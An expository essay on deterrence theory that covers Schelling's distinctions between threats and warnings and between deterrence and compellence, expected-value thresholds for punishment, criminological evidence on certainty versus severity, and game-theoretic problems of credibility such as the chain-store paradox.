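# How Credible Threats Deter, and How Deterring an Act Differs from Punishing It

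## What a deterrent threat is

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade someone not to do something. A city that fines drivers for parking in front of a fire station practises it, and so does a state that threatens to answer an invasion with missiles. Both threats succeed when nobody has to carry them out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) observed that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. A parent who promises too big a present for good behaviour has to buy it, but threatening too big a punishment adds no burden if the child behaves.

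A deterrent threat concerns a choice that the other person has not made yet. Punishment comes after the choice, too late to change it. The two are easy to confuse because they often use the same tools. Schelling gives the example of jail in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. A jail meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds if it holds many of them, whereas one meant to frighten people out of committing crimes succeeds if few people are inside.

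Deterrence also differs from stopping someone by force. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2022) distinguishes harming a person so that he cannot commit a wrong, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence, from threatening him so that he decides against it. She argues that the moral rules differ too, and that a military commander, for example, may sometimes threaten disproportionate retaliation that it would ordinarily be wrong to inflict.

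Successful deterrence is hard to see, because a border can be quiet either because a threat worked or because the neighbour had no interest in invading. It is also a mistake to assume that violence played no part wherever none occurred. Schelling points out that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but that violence still made the Danes submit.

The theory took shape early in the nuclear age. William Kaufmann published his essay "The Requirements of Deterrence" in 1956. Bernard Brodie's *The Anatomy of Deterrence* (1959) traced American interest in the subject to the premise that no favourable result could ever justify the losses of total war. Schelling's first book on strategy followed in 1960. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) set out to join two ideas that strategists had kept apart, discouraging an attack and being ready to fight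 one. Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, which contains the chapter on violence, appeared in 1966. A later survey, *Deterrence theory* (2010), still cites all four writers. But the reasoning is much older than nuclear weapons. Cesare Beccaria in 1764 and Jeremy Bentham in 1789 had argued that the point of punishing crime is to prevent it, and that a penalty does so by outweighing what the offender hopes to gain. Schelling knew that criminal law had long relied on deterrence, but complained that legal scholars had produced hardly any explicit theory of it for him to borrow. That complaint seems unfair to Bentham.

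### Deterring and compelling

The challenger is the party that may do the unwanted thing, and the defender is the party that threatens a response. In deterrence, the defender wants the challenger to leave things as they are, so it prepares and then waits. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, gives the everyday example of a driver who puts his car in another driver's way. The other driver then decides whether they collide, just as an attacker decides whether to enter a minefield.

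"Compellence" is Schelling's word for using a threat to make someone do something, or stop something already under way. A landlord who turns off the water until the tenant moves out is using compellence. President Truman used it in June 1945, after French forces under de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and meant to annex it. He told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French could not do without the supplies, so they withdrew.

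Most of the practical differences come from who has to act first. A minefield can stay in place indefinitely, and the people who laid it hope it is never set off. A demand to leave needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can always comply later, and the deadline has to allow enough time to comply. "Stay where you are" is also a clearer instruction than "go back", which doesn't specify how far. Everyone understood what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to resist, but if Western troops had marched to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, it would have been unclear where they would stop.

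Compelling someone also tends to mean hurting them *until* they act, whereas a deterrent threat is to hurt them *if* they act. The harm used to compel therefore has to be one that can be continued, and some very frightening harms can't be. Schelling's example comes from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive says nothing, because he knows that he couldn't tell the pirates anything with his throat cut.

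### Punishment and denial

A railway that wants its passengers to buy tickets can send inspectors through the trains to fine anyone without one, or it can install gates that open only for a ticket. The inspectors are an example of deterrence by punishment, which means threatening a penalty that follows the act even if the act succeeds. The fare-dodger gets the ride but is then fined. The gates are an example of deterrence by denial, which means making the act likely to fail. The terms go back to Snyder, and Yamashita still uses them in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* as part of the framework for studying the Western alliance. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade* describes the same two routes from the side of the adversary, who is deterred because he expects either to fail or to suffer too great a penalty if he succeeds.

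A military example of denial is defending a coast with enough guns and troops to repel a landing. The purest case of punishment is the nuclear threat. The United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack. Schelling observes that a hundred million deaths would not help stop that attack, especially if they all came afterwards.

Denial may use the same fortifications as plain defence, but they deter only if the challenger knows about them. A hidden gun can sink a landing craft, but it cannot deter the landing. Denial also differs from punishment in what the defender must do once the attack comes. Much of a denial strategy is already in place when the challenger arrives, whereas somebody has to order a reprisal when it can no longer save what the challenger has taken. Many measures combine denial and punishment. A minefield, for example, slows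 an advance and also kills people in it.

### What the challenger has to believe

Capability is the means to carry out the threat. A parent lacks it when threatening to cancel a holiday that nobody has booked, and a state lacks it when threatening to bomb a capital beyond the range of its aircraft.

Credibility is the degree to which the challenger believes that the defender can and will carry out its threat. According to Schelling, other motorists give taxi drivers plenty of room because they know that taxi drivers don't care about dents and scratches. Even a determined defender may lack credibility if the challenger doubts the threat. Rome damaged its credibility in Spain by declining to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal. When Roman envoys then asked the Volciani, another Spanish people, to side with Rome against Carthage, an elder advised them to look for allies in some place that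 had never heard of Saguntum. Schelling uses the story to illustrate broken commitments to friends, but it also applies to threats against enemies, because a promise to defend an ally is also a threat against whoever might attack it.

A red line is the stated point at which a threat will be carried out. Schelling gives the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No step is much worse than the one they have just allowed. States have the same problem. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to a Communist attack on Quemoy, an island near the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault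 on Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. That line was deliberately vague, but even a line on a map leaves doubtful cases, because no government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across the border.

Assurance is the promise, usually unspoken, that a challenger who refrains will come to no harm. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands that he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling's vague threat of fatherly anger was making some impression on one child at home when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," which implied that behaving would not prevent the anger. Likewise, a government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back and a strong reason to strike first.

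A threat deters through the difference between what the defender will do if the challenger acts and what the defender will do otherwise. If the response is certain either way, it deters nobody, however terrible it is.

The defender has to communicate all this to the challenger. HCSS's *Deterrence Warning Messages* (2025), a guide for NATO by a research institute in The Hague, treats communication as half of the problem and criticizes scholars for mostly studying the other half, the choice of what to threaten. The message need not be verbal. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* counts moving troops to a border as a threat when a state does it to show its adversary what will happen if it ignores an earlier demand.

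### Threats and warnings

A landowner who finds a trespasser in his garden might say he will call the police, which he would do anyway. He might instead say he will shoot, though almost any landowner would much rather not shoot a stranger over a trampled flowerbed. Schelling calls the first statement a warning and reserves the word "threat" for the second. A statement is a warning if the defender would still want to carry it out once the challenger has gone ahead, and a threat if he would rather not.

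A pair of military examples comes close to this. *Arms and Influence* remarks that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had deliberated over whether this was the right policy. People defend their own country, and an invader can expect them to. But going to war with Germany over Poland was a policy decision, and a British government might have decided otherwise.

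The linguistic distinction between threats and warnings is a little different. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* classifies threats as statements that both commit the speaker to something and try to get the hearer to do something. In a warning, the speaker only assures the hearer that something is true. By that standard, the landowner's remark about the police looks like a threat, since he commits himself to calling them and wants the man to leave. Schelling's distinction seems more useful for deterrence because it identifies the statements that a challenger has grounds to doubt. A believable warning can even help both sides by telling the trespasser something he would have wanted to know. To believe a threat, he needs some further reason to think that the speaker will do something he would prefer to avoid.

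Threats and warnings can also be stages of one process. If a defender first arranges matters so that he will have to respond, and then tells the challenger, he is in effect giving a warning, because he is reporting a fact about his incentives, though one he created himself. Everyday usage ignores this distinction, and the HCSS guide's "warning messages" include what Schelling would have called threats.

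### The example game

A deterrent threat can be modelled as a small game. In the mathematical sense, a game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a number (a payoff) for how much each player likes each outcome. In this game, the challenger moves first, and either refrains or acts. If it acts, the defender either lets the act pass or carries out the threat. The challenger might be a householder thinking of building a fence a metre over the boundary, and the defender a neighbour who has threatened an expensive lawsuit. Or the challenger might be a state that would like to seize a disputed island, and the defender a rival that has threatened war. The payoffs in this game are invented.

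| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger refrains | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger acts and the defender lets it pass | +4 | −5 |
| The challenger acts and the defender carries out the threat | −6 | −8 |

Payoffs can be compared only within a column, so the table does not imply that losing the island hurts the defender more than winning it pleases the challenger. Schelling analysed a game with the same structure, in which the first player gets 0, 1 or −X and the second gets 1, 0 or −Y. Dividing the challenger's payoffs by 4 gives 0, 1 and −1.5. Dividing the defender's by 5 and then adding 1 gives 1, 0 and −0.6. The game in the table is therefore Schelling's with X = 1.5 and Y = 0.6, on a different scale.

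The challenger would gain 4 by acting unopposed, so there is something to deter. If it preferred the status quo even to acting unopposed, it would refrain without any threat, and *Deterrence theory* notes that this is not really successful deterrence. The 0 for refraining assumes the challenger is assured that it won't be punished if it refrains. A challenger who expected the lawsuit or the war regardless would expect −6 for refraining too. Both sides prefer the top row to the bottom one, so they share an interest in avoiding the fight, however much they disagree about the fence. Without that shared interest, there would be no bargain for a threat to enforce. Whether the −6 is enough to deter the challenger depends on how likely the challenger thinks it is.

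The payoffs in the defender's column make this a threat rather than a warning. If damages from a lawsuit would raise the −8 to −3, the defender would sue, and would only need to tell the neighbor so. As things stand, once the fence is up, suing leaves the defender 3 points worse off than doing nothing, and the neighbor can work that out too.

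## How likely and how costly a penalty must be

In the example game, the challenger gains 4 if the defender lets the act pass and loses 6 if the defender carries out the threat. Let q be the challenger's estimate of the probability that the defender will carry it out. The expected value of acting is then 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q. Refraining is worth 0, so the challenger refrains when q is above 0.4. A householder who sees a 30% chance of the lawsuit builds the fence, because the expected value is +1. If the householder sees a 50% chance, the expected value is −1, so they don't build it.

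For any gain g and any net loss c, the same steps give the condition for refraining:

q > g / (g + c)

The loss c is net because the challenger keeps its gain even when it is penalized. The lawsuit takes 10 points from a householder who would otherwise be 4 up, which leaves him 6 down. The full penalty is therefore g + c, and the threshold is the gain divided by the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, and doubling it again lowers it only to 0.1. A penalty smaller than the gain never deters, even when it is certain. If the fence is worth 4 and the fine is 3, the householder still comes out 1 ahead.

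The units make no difference. On Schelling's scale the gain is 1 and the loss is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + 1.5) is again 0.4.

### When refraining is unsafe, and when the act may fail

So far refraining has been worth exactly 0. Suppose instead that the challenger expects war anyway with probability r, and that war would leave it at −6 whether or not it had seized the island. Refraining is then worth −6r. The challenger holds back only if 4 − 10q is less than −6r, which means:

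q > 0.4 + 0.6r

If the challenger thinks an unprovoked war is as likely as not, r is 0.5 and q must be above 0.7.

A defender can also lose a deterrent it already has if the challenger comes to expect an unprovoked attack. Suppose the challenger puts q, the chance of retaliation, at 0.6. That is well above the 0.4 needed when r, the chance of an unprovoked attack, is zero, but the threat stops working once r passes one third. Buying more missiles may not help much, because they can make both retaliation and an unprovoked attack more believable. If a purchase raises q and r by ten percentage points each, the threshold for q rises by six, so the defender's margin grows by only four.

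For deterrence by denial, let d be the challenger's estimate of the probability that its attempt will fail, and e the cost to it of a failed attempt. Trying is worth g(1 − d) − ed, so the challenger refrains when:

d > g / (g + e)

If success would gain someone 4 and failure would lose them 1, the attempt must be more than 80% likely to fail to deter them. The figure is so high because the loss from failure is small. A fare-dodger stopped at the ticket gate loses a minute and can try the next gate. If he lost nothing, any chance of getting through would make it worth trying. An invader who fails on a defended beach may lose the whole landing force. If that loss is 16 and the gain is still 4, a failure chance just above 20% is enough to deter him.

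Partial denial can still add a lot to deterrence when it is combined with a penalty. Suppose that a barrier makes half of all attempts fail, and that the defender may impose the 10-point penalty on anyone who tries, successful or not. With a gain of 4 from success and a loss of 1 from failure, an attempt is worth 1.5 on average before the penalty, so the barrier alone would deter nobody. But the threat of punishment now deters if the probability of the penalty is above 0.15, compared with 0.4 without the barrier.

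### Beliefs and true odds

All these probabilities are the challenger's own estimates, so the true odds affect the decision only through what the challenger has learned about them. A householder who wrongly thinks nobody sues over a metre of garden will build the fence, and a government that mistakes a real threat for a bluff will invade.

People seem to learn surprisingly little about how likely they are to be punished. *Arrested Development*, an article on deterrence policy, cites four studies that compared the actual risk of arrest and punishment with what people believed it to be, and none found any relation. The article also quotes the criminologist Daniel Nagin's warning that even if people who expect punishment commit fewer crimes, a government cannot use that fact unless its policies change what people expect.

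People do notice some changes in penalties. In the United States, penalties rise sharply when offenders become old enough for adult court, often at 18. In *Deterrence*, a chapter for a collection on criminal justice reform, Nagin describes Randi Hjalmarsson's analysis of survey data on young men passing that age. On average, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. One possible reason is that a rise of five points changes the decision only of someone who was less than five points short of being deterred, and there may not be many such people at any one moment.

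### Becker's model of crime

Criminal law is a better place to test the calculation than diplomacy, because crimes are far more common than wars and criminal penalties vary from place to place and year to year. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) summarize the traditional view that punishment deters more when it is more certain, more severe and swifter. A government cannot work out from this view how much certainty, for example, is worth giving up for more severity.

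The economist Gary Becker offered a way to work that out in 1968, in an essay that appeared again in a 1974 collection, *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility is higher than what they could get by spending their time on something else. The expected utility is:

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence (including any thrill), and f is the punishment expressed in money. U converts money into utility, the same sort of number as the payoffs in the example game. Becker thought this made special theories of the criminal mind unnecessary, because criminals might want the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

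Certainty and severity become interchangeable if offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. The formula then reduces to Y − pf, which is the 4 − 10q of the example game when Y is 4 and f is 10. Only the product of p and f matters, so a 40% chance of losing 10 deters as well as a 4% chance of losing 100. Because catching people costs money, Becker concluded that, if offenders were risk-neutral, society would lose least by catching very few of them and punishing those few enormously. The case was even stronger if offenders disliked risk, because a small chance of a huge loss would then deter them more than a larger chance of a smaller loss with the same average.

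Becker did not think real offenders were like this. He noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought the probability of conviction mattered more than the punishment. He also cited estimates for seven serious crimes, based on data from American states, that mostly agreed. In his model, the probability can matter more only if offenders enjoy risk.

A 50% chance of one year in prison and a 5% chance of ten years both average six months. People who dislike risk fear the second more, while people who like risk fear the first more because it gives them a smaller chance of escaping punishment. So if the first deters more crime, Becker has to infer that criminals like risk.

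Nagin's chapter contains a less exotic explanation. An arrest can cost someone his job and the good opinion of his family before any judge has passed sentence. Suppose those losses come to 6 and the sentence to 4, so that the full penalty is 10, and suppose that the offence is worth 4 and the chance of arrest is 25%. The expected penalty is 2.5, which is too low to deter. Doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 5, which is enough. Doubling the sentence raises it only to 3.5, because the sentence was less than half of what the offender stood to lose. Nobody in this example has any taste for risk. (The numbers are invented.)

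### Certainty against severity

Most reviewers now accept that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Tyler's (2025) review of research on how people perceive the risk of punishment ranks certainty first, swiftness second and severity last. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, called the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment.

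Nagin's 2013 review for economists, also called *Deterrence*, gives more specific evidence for this view. Studies of changes in police presence consistently find that it deters crime, whereas studies of lengthening already long sentences find at most a modest effect. His later chapter narrows the claim further, because the certainty of punishment is a product of several probabilities: the police must catch the offender, a prosecutor must charge him, a court must convict him and a judge must impose the penalty. Almost all the evidence is about catching offenders, so a legislature can't cite it in support of a law that makes prison mandatory after conviction.

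Nagin is also less sure than Tyler about swiftness. Few researchers have studied it, and the theory is ambiguous. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

Much of the best evidence on policing comes from events that changed police presence for reasons unrelated to the crime rate. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery, which officers on the street can help prevent, rose sharply, while fraud rose much less. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied crime around the National Mall in Washington during 2002 and 2003, when the government raised the terrorism alert four times. Crime fell during the alerts, when, by anecdotal accounts, police presence went up by half.

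In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled patrols at some of the city's highest-crime addresses and corners, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin cites a review of nine such evaluations. Seven found significant reductions in crime, and the review found no sign that much crime had moved to neighbouring streets.

These studies do not measure the effect of q alone. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, by standing where someone might otherwise commit a crime. He finds little evidence that faster responses or better detective work raise the risk of arrest much. A thief who sees a police officer outside a shop expects that he would be arrested and would not get the goods, so he is deterred partly by denial. Some of the advantage that criminologists credit to the certainty of punishment may therefore come from visible protection.

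### Separating the threat from the prison

Longer sentences can reduce crime without deterring anyone, because a prisoner can't burgle houses while he is locked up. Criminologists call this incapacitation. If crime falls after a tougher law, the cause could be deterrence or incapacitation. Legislatures also often toughen the law because crime has risen, which makes the law's effect harder to measure. A clean test of deterrence needs people who are all free but face different penalties for the same crime.

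In July 2006 Italy's parliament, under pressure over crowded prisons, took up to three years off the sentences of most inmates who had committed their crimes before 2 May. The prison population dropped from 60,710 to 38,847 on 1 August. If a freed prisoner committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it, he would also have to serve the rest of his old sentence.

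Two men with identical sentences enter prison a year apart and are released early on the same day, the first with one year unserved and the second with two. If each then commits a robbery that carries ten years, the unserved time is added, so the first faces eleven years and the second twelve. The difference comes only from the date each entered prison, which Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) treated as close to random in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*. They followed 20,950 former inmates for seven months, during which 11.5% went back to prison on a new charge. The rate was 10.2% among those with more time unserved than was typical for their original sentence, and 12.9% among those with less. Each additional month of threatened prison lowered the probability of return by 0.16 percentage points.

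Everyone in the sample was free, so incapacitation cannot explain the gap. But among people with the same sentence, those who faced an extra month in prison for reoffending had also served a month less. If time in prison makes people more likely to reoffend, those who left earlier would have reoffended less even without the threat. Drago and colleagues could not separate the two effects, so they relied on earlier research suggesting that extra time served does not increase reoffending. On that assumption, they estimated that a 25% longer expected sentence would cut reoffending over seven months by about 18%, a large effect of severity. But former inmates who had received relatively long sentences did not seem to respond to the threat.

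California's "three strikes" law threatened a much larger penalty, since a third conviction for one of the listed serious or violent felonies could bring 25 years to life. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time in prison, but only the first group faced the third-strike sentence at their next such conviction, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than the second group's.

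Commentators describe the size of that effect inconsistently. Drago and colleagues write that criminals with two strikes "substantially" reduced their activity, whereas Nagin calls the effect moderate on one page and small on another. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the value of the crimes avoided. At that cost, the policy should arguably have achieved more than a 20% reduction.

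Three-strikes laws may even have increased homicides. A robber who already faces life in prison has little more to lose by killing a witness, so the threat gives him little reason to stop at robbery. Marvell and Moody (2001) examined the 24 states that passed these laws between 1993 and 1995, and found that the laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They found little sign of a compensating fall in other crime. The mechanism is plausible, but this is a large increase to attribute to what they call "a few criminals", and comparisons between states over time can reflect other causes.

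Other studies found no clear evidence that harsher penalties deter crime. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for people with criminal records who committed gun crimes, and Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig detected no effect on homicide. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked in Florida's records for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when adult penalties begin. The drop was tiny and could easily have been due to chance.

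Nagin reconciles these results by arguing that adding a few months to a short sentence deters, while adding years to a long one hardly does. He cites a randomized trial by David Weisburd and colleagues on unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. The trial tested compellence rather than deterrence, since the debtors had to do something. But it fits the pattern, as does the Italian pardon, where the additional threats were short and the people with long sentences were not deterred. The basic threshold does not predict this pattern for a single offender, who is either deterred or not, but it could arise across a population if the first few months deter most of the people whom a longer sentence can deter.

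Hawaii's HOPE programme relied on small, near-certain penalties. Judges warned people on probation that every failed drug test or missed appointment would mean a few days in jail, starting almost at once. In a randomized trial that Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman published in 2009, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The result seemed to support near-certain penalties, but in 2016 Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported that a replication at four sites, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, had found no overall reduction in new arrests.

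The threshold could explain the difference if a few days in jail outweighed the gain from breaking the rules for people in Hawaii but not elsewhere. But nobody measured those gains, and the same formula could have explained the opposite result. The replication is a good reason not to assume that "swift and certain" penalties will work everywhere. The evidence that visible policing deters is much broader.

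### Counting successes between states

Criminologists can count crimes, and when a threat prevents some burglaries, the total falls, though usually not to zero. Wars are rare, and a threat that prevents one may leave no event to record. *Deterrence theory* calls testing the theory difficult, and political scientists have argued for decades about what to count.

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected historical crises in which one state threatened another state's ally or client, and that other state, the defender, threatened to respond. They counted a case as a success if the attack did not come, and used statistics to find out which conditions made success more likely. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein rejected most of the cases in a 1990 article subtitled *The Elusive Dependent Variable*. They argued that many of the cases lacked good evidence that the supposed attacker had intended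 to attack, or that the supposed defender had tried to deter it. Huth and Russett replied the same year in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, defending their classifications and the use of explicit rules for every case.

Counting bluffs as successes can make deterrence look more effective than it is. Suppose eight of twenty crises end in an attack. If the other twelve count as successes, deterrence has a success rate of 60%. But if seven of those twelve challengers were bluffing and would never have attacked, excluding them leaves five successes in thirteen cases, or 38%.

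Lebow and Stein seem right in principle, because nobody can be deterred from something he was not going to do, but their standard is very hard to apply. A leader who backs down has good reason to say that he never meant to attack, and his archives may be closed or may contain only the version he preferred. Insisting on proof of intent will therefore exclude some real successes along with the bluffs, but few failures, because an invasion is strong evidence of intent.

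The most effective threats may prevent the crisis as well as the war, a larger problem that even perfect knowledge of intentions would not solve. Political scientists call preventing the crisis general deterrence. In immediate deterrence, by contrast, a defender tries to stop a challenger that is already seriously considering an attack. James Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) examines the resulting bias. To see how it can arise, suppose that a hundred challengers would each like to take territory from a neighbour, and that half of the neighbours have a strong ally and half a weak one.

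| | Strong ally | Weak ally |
|---|---|---|
| Possible challengers | 50 | 50 |
| Challengers that start a crisis | 5 | 20 |
| Challengers that go on to attack | 4 | 10 |

Challengers attacked only 8% of the neighbours with strong allies, compared with 20% of the others. Yet strong allies look less effective to a researcher who studies only the crises, because they prevented an attack in one crisis out of five, while weak allies did so in ten out of twenty. This comparison is misleading because a challenger already knows about a strong ally before it starts a crisis. The few that go ahead anyway are unusually determined or think the ally will stay out, so a further warning is unlikely to change their minds.

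People can make the same mistake with crime. Nagin points out that arrests per reported crime are a poor measure of the risk that criminals face, because they leave out every opportunity that someone passed up as too dangerous. If a bank is so well guarded that only a foolish person would rob it, the arrest rate for robbing it measures only how often the police catch foolish robbers.

A better test would include the pairs of states that never reached a crisis. *Deterrence theory* cites work that tries to identify every pair with a real opportunity for conflict, so that years without a crisis count too. This removes some of the bias but brings back the problem of motive, since many of those pairs are at peace because neither side wants anything from the other. The Italian researchers could compare people whose threatened sentences differed almost by chance, whereas governments often choose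 their allies partly based on how likely they think an attack is.

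## Why a threat may not be believed

So far q, the challenger's estimate of the chance that the defender will carry out its threat, could be any number. A challenger who knows the defender's payoffs can work it out. In the example game, the householder can ask what his neighbour would do once the fence was up. Suing would leave the neighbour at −8 instead of −5, whatever the neighbour had said beforehand, so he won't sue. Therefore q is zero, and the householder builds.

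This method is backward induction, which means working out the last mover's best choice first and reasoning back to the start. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the householder's choice. Even if a lawsuit would leave him at −600, he would still build, because he doesn't expect one.

### Threats that nobody tests

A challenger who holds back because of a threat never finds out whether it was a bluff, so an empty threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium. This is the standard solution of a game: a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only his own. A strategy is a complete plan, which covers even situations that never arise. The table gives the householder's payoff first and the neighbour's second.

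| | Neighbour plans to sue over a fence | Neighbour plans to let a fence stand |
|---|---|---|
| Householder refrains | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Householder builds | −6, −8 | +4, −5 |

The householder building the fence and the neighbour letting it stand is one Nash equilibrium, the one given by backward induction. There is another in which the householder doesn't build because the neighbour would sue. If the householder built, his payoff would fall from 0 to −6. The neighbour can't gain by dropping his plan to sue, since without a fence he gets 0 whatever he plans.

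In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter solution, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is roughly the rest of the game from any decision onwards, including decisions that nobody ever reaches. Once the fence is up, only the neighbour has a choice left, and his best choice is not to sue. His plan to sue therefore fails the test, which leaves only the equilibrium in which the householder builds.

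In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) uses a three-move crisis to show how much an analysis based on the ordinary Nash equilibrium can miss. A challenger may escalate, the defender may then resist or give in, and a challenger that meets resistance must attack or back down. The challenger's payoff is 10 for winning and −10 for backing down. Its payoff for war is −12 if it is weak but only −1 if it is tough. Excluding strategies that involve random choice, the game has the same three Nash equilibria for both types of challenger.

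Backward induction predicts a different outcome for each challenger. The weak challenger would back down if the defender resisted, so the defender would resist, and the challenger never starts the crisis. The tough challenger would attack if the defender resisted. The defender would then lose 15, but it would lose only 10 by giving in, so it gives in, and the tough challenger escalates and wins.

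Assurances, like threats, have to be credible. In another of Slantchev's games, the second player gets 1 by escalating after the first player has held back and 0 by leaving him alone, so a promise to leave him alone is not credible. The second player would also rather give in than fight. The first player therefore expects to lose 1 if he holds back and gain 1 if he escalates, so he escalates.

### The chain-store game

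Selten invented a game in which a defender has no reason to punish the first challenger, even though many others may follow. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one local trader could open a rival shop. The traders decide one after another, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a trader stays out, he gets 1 from using his money elsewhere, and the chain gets 5. If he opens a shop, the chain can either share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them both 0.

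In the twentieth town, the chain has no later traders to deter. A price war would earn it 0 instead of 2, so it shares the market, and the trader, who can foresee this, opens his shop. Fighting in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter the last trader, because he knows the chain won't fight in town 20. A price war in town 19 would therefore cost the chain 2 and gain it nothing. The trader there can foresee this too, so he opens. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All 20 traders open, and the chain earns 40 in total, instead of the 100 it would have earned if its threat had kept everyone out.

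Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, described a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behaviour. He found no mistake in the backward induction, but he expected well-informed players not to follow it. He thought that explaining this would require a theory of limited rationality, in which a person can understand the rational solution and still not act on it.

Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, illustrates why they might disobey it. Suppose the first seven traders trust the induction and open, and the chain fights all seven. According to the induction, the chain will share the market with the eighth trader, but it was also supposed to share with the first seven. If he and the next eight stay out, the chain makes 45 from those nine towns, more than it would have made by sharing the market in all 20, with four towns still to go. Each price war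 costs it 2 and each trader it frightens off is worth an extra 3, so frightening off five is enough to recover the cost of the seven fights. The induction holds only if the eighth trader treats the price wars as mistakes and learns nothing from them about what the chain will do next.

Robert Rosenthal argued that players in such games should put a probability on each later move instead of relying on a Nash equilibrium. If a trader puts probability q on a price war, opening a shop is worth 2(1 − q) to him and staying out is worth 1, so he stays out if q is above 1/2. Other economists have shown that even a small doubt about the chain's payoffs can make it worthwhile for the chain to fight price wars to protect its reputation.

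The paradox makes backward induction look unreliable over a long series of encounters in which each challenger can watch what the defender does. It does much less to make a neighbour's threat believable when that neighbour will only have one dispute over a fence.

### Retaliation after a nuclear attack

A full-scale nuclear attack is more like the single fence, because a country that has lost its cities has few later challengers to deter. If its missile submarines survived, launching the missiles would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back, and it might provoke a second attack on whatever is left. In the example, losing the cities would subtract 1,000 from both of the defender's payoffs, leaving −1,005 if the surviving government does nothing and −1,008 if it retaliates. The 1,000 doesn't affect the choice because it is lost either way.

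A threat to retaliate is harder to believe when the attack is on an ally, because the defender's own cities are still standing and retaliation would put them at risk.

The early strategists knew about this problem. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that, for deterrence, "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us." Schelling listed among the paradoxes of deterrence that seeming fully rational does not always help a government. In *Double deterrence*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2023) quotes both remarks as evidence that classical deterrence theory, which grew up around these writers, contradicts itself, because it assumes that a government is rational when someone else is deterring it and irrational when it is doing the deterring. Each superpower was supposed to be doing both at once during the Cold War.

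Zagare had already made the case with Marc Kilgour in their book *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), which concentrates on Chicken, a game that many classical theorists used as a model of a nuclear crisis. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each driver most prefers that only the other swerves, then that both swerve, then swerving alone, and least prefers a crash. When the players are states, swerving stands for leaving the status quo alone, and a crash stands for nuclear war.

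Chicken has two Nash equilibria without randomizing, and in each, one driver keeps going and the other swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because a driver does better to keep going if the other swerves. A crash isn't one either, because either driver would rather have swerved. Chicken therefore doesn't easily explain why the superpowers left each other alone for so long. In the third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random. If the four results are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, each driver keeps going half the time and they crash in a quarter of their encounters, which fits the Cold War even less well.

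The criticism applies to Chicken but is somewhat unfair to Schelling, who did not expect anyone to believe a bare threat just because it was terrible. Much of his work is about ways to change the defender's choice before the challenger moves. Zagare and Kilgour devote a chapter to several attempts to resolve the contradiction, including threats that leave the outcome partly to chance, and conclude that none succeeds.

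### Perfect deterrence theory

Zagare and Kilgour call their alternative perfect deterrence theory, after Selten's criterion of perfection, which requires players to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never reach. In their theory, a threat is credible only if the defender would rather carry it out than give way. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "credible", and every threat that meets this condition would be a warning by Schelling's definition.

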